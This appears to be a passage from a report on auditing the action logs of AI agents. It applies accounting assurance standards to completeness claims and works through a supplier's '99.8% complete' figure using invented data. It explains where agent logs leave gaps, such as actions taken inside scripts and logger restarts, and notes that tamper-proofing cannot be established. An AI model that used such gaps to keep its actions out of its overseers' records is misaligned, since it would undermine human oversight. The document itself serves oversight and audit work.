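*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an accountants' standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers assurance on subjects other than past financial results, so a practitioner could use it to check someone else's statement about an agent's log. It counts omissions as misstatements, whether or not they were intentional.

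Suitable criteria under the standard must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. A reference population isn't neutral if the operator has drawn it to avoid known gaps. If the operator limits the work so much that the practitioner won't be able to reach a conclusion, the practitioner must normally decline the job.

Once work has begun, the practitioner may agree to change the terms only with a reasonable justification, and must not disregard evidence obtained before the change. If an operator found 40 calendar invitations missing from the log and then proposed a narrower definition that excluded them, the practitioner would still have to take those gaps into account.

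If two sources disagree, IAASB requires the practitioner to work out what further procedures would resolve the disagreement and to consider how it affects the rest of the work. An auditor who finds four emails at the gateway and three in the log therefore has to do more than report 75% completeness. The gap may also cast doubt on other figures from the same logger.

Practitioners can give two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, they reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and state an opinion. For limited assurance, they accept a higher risk and state only whether they noticed anything that suggests a material misstatement. A buyer who reads that a log has been "independently assured" should ask which level the supplier paid for.

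The completeness assertion in IAASB's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019) allows no gaps. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, gives its wording as "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded". A log that is 99.8% complete doesn't meet that definition, so the auditor has to judge whether the missing 0.2% is material, meaning important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the log. No percentage can settle this, because events differ so much in importance. The occurrence assertion requires that recorded events happened and that they belong to the organisation. For an agent's log, the second requirement is like checking whether the agent sent an email or a person sent it from the agent's account.

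Zhao and colleagues borrow the structure of these standards for their auditable claims but leave out materiality, sampling and the auditor's independence. Their method can therefore show whether a claim is checkable, but an auditor still has to decide how much checking is enough.

### What a report should state

Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure to accompany any agent system. It shows which actions the system records, which phases of its work the log covers, which policies a program can check from the log, how far the log identifies who was responsible, what protects the log from changes, and what happens if logs are missing. They fill it in for Aegis, a firewall for tool calls that some of them helped build. Aegis signs and hash-chains its records, but they report that it has no built-in way to recover missing logs.

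The card describes well what a log should contain, but none of its questions requires a measured completeness figure, so an operator could fill it in without testing anything. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they offer no guidance on what level of completeness is enough.

A report on a measured figure needs nine more items. The examples continue the earlier comparison of an agent's log with a mail gateway and add some invented details.

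| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Reference population | Every external email that agent version 2.4.1 sent from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Independent source | The mail gateway's delivery log, which the IT department runs |
| Matching rules and exemptions | By identifier, then by recipient and attachment hash within 60 seconds; no exemptions; sent to the client on 20 February |
| Positive control | The auditor deleted 20 entries from a copy of the log, and the program found all 20 gaps |
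| Exclusions | 12 emails that a person sent; completeness is 96.0% without them and 94.8% if they count as missing |
| Results by type | 99.0% of 400 emails with attachments; 93.9% of 588 without |
| Interval | None for March, because the auditor checked every email in the gateway's log; 94.5% to 97.0% for the underlying rate, if losses are independent |
| Who measured | An auditor whom the client paid; the IT department exported the gateway's log |
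| Data for recomputation | The list of identifiers with the result for each, and the matching program |

Whether a completeness figure needs an uncertainty interval depends on how it is used. A comparison that covers every email in March has no sampling error for March, although matching errors remain. A prediction of April's losses based on that comparison needs an interval, which should be wider if the March losses came in blocks.

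Reporting completeness separately for each type of event prevents a high score on a large, easily logged class from hiding a low score on a small one, such as model updates. DEMM-Bench's companion paper, *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), warns that organisations can raise an overall rating by choosing the properties that an audit won't test. It proposes basing the rating on the lowest score instead. For a log, that would mean reporting the completeness of the worst class alongside the average.

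The same paper describes two other ways to mislead. An organisation can cite the most permissive published threshold, or install several kinds of log for show and present their number as proof that they are sufficient.

### Appraising "our logs are 99.8% complete"

Suppose a supplier advertises an office agent with the claim "our logs are 99.8% complete". A buyer can ask about each part of that claim.

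| Words | Question | Supplier's answer | Answer that would sink the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our logs" | Which version, and where did it run? | Version 3.2, on the supplier's test servers | "A version with a different logger from yours" |
| "are" | When did you test it? | On 14 September 2026, in one afternoon | "We don't have a date" |
| "99.8%" | What did you count? | 4,990 of 5,000 direct tool calls that the supplier's engineers planted | "The calls in the log" |
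| "99.8%" | What did you leave out? | 200 more calls, from two runs in which the logger restarted | "We didn't keep the runs that failed" |
| "complete" | What must an entry contain? | The tool, the time and all arguments | "Only the tool's name" |

The fourth answer invalidates the advertised figure. The buyer asks for the data from the two excluded runs and finds that the log lacks 140 of their 200 calls. The test should measure whether a logger loses entries when it restarts, so those calls belong in the result. With them included, the log contains 5,050 of 5,200 planted calls, or 97.1%, and the loss is about 14 times as large as advertised.

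The other ten losses all happened within one minute, when a storage server stalled, so they were not independent. If they had been, 4,990 of 5,000 would give an interval from 99.6% to 99.9%. But one stall in an afternoon is compatible with an average of up to 5.6 per afternoon. At ten losses per stall, the true completeness could have been as low as 98.9%, even without the restarts.

No test covered actions taken inside scripts. If the buyer's agent takes a tenth of its actions inside scripts, and the log has no separate entries for those but has entries for 97.1% of the rest, only about 87% of the agent's actions would have an entry.

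The supplier ran no positive control, but the buyer can add one by deleting 20 entries from a copy of the log and rerunning the matching program. The missing control matters less than it would after a perfect score, because the ten reported losses show that the program can find at least some gaps. The bigger concerns are that the engineers who planted the calls also wrote the logger, and that the planted order numbers all began with "TEST". The buyer should check whether any setting treats such orders differently, or repeat the test with ordinary numbers.

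If the supplier had refused to hand over the list of planted calls and the log, the buyer could not have checked any of this and should have given the figure no weight. A claim that the logs are also tamper-proof would need separate evidence. For a similar claim, Zhao and colleagues require checking the signatures and the chain against a checkpoint that another party holds, but they conclude that even this could not establish that a log is tamper-proof.

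The supplier could defend a weaker statement:

> On 14 September 2026, our engineers planted 5,200 direct tool calls on test servers running version 3.2. The log recorded the tool, time and arguments for 5,050 of them (97.1%). All 150 losses came from two logger restarts and one storage fault, too few incidents to predict the loss rate in normal use. We did not test scripts, delegated tasks or deliberate omission. The list of calls, the log and the matching program are available to customers.
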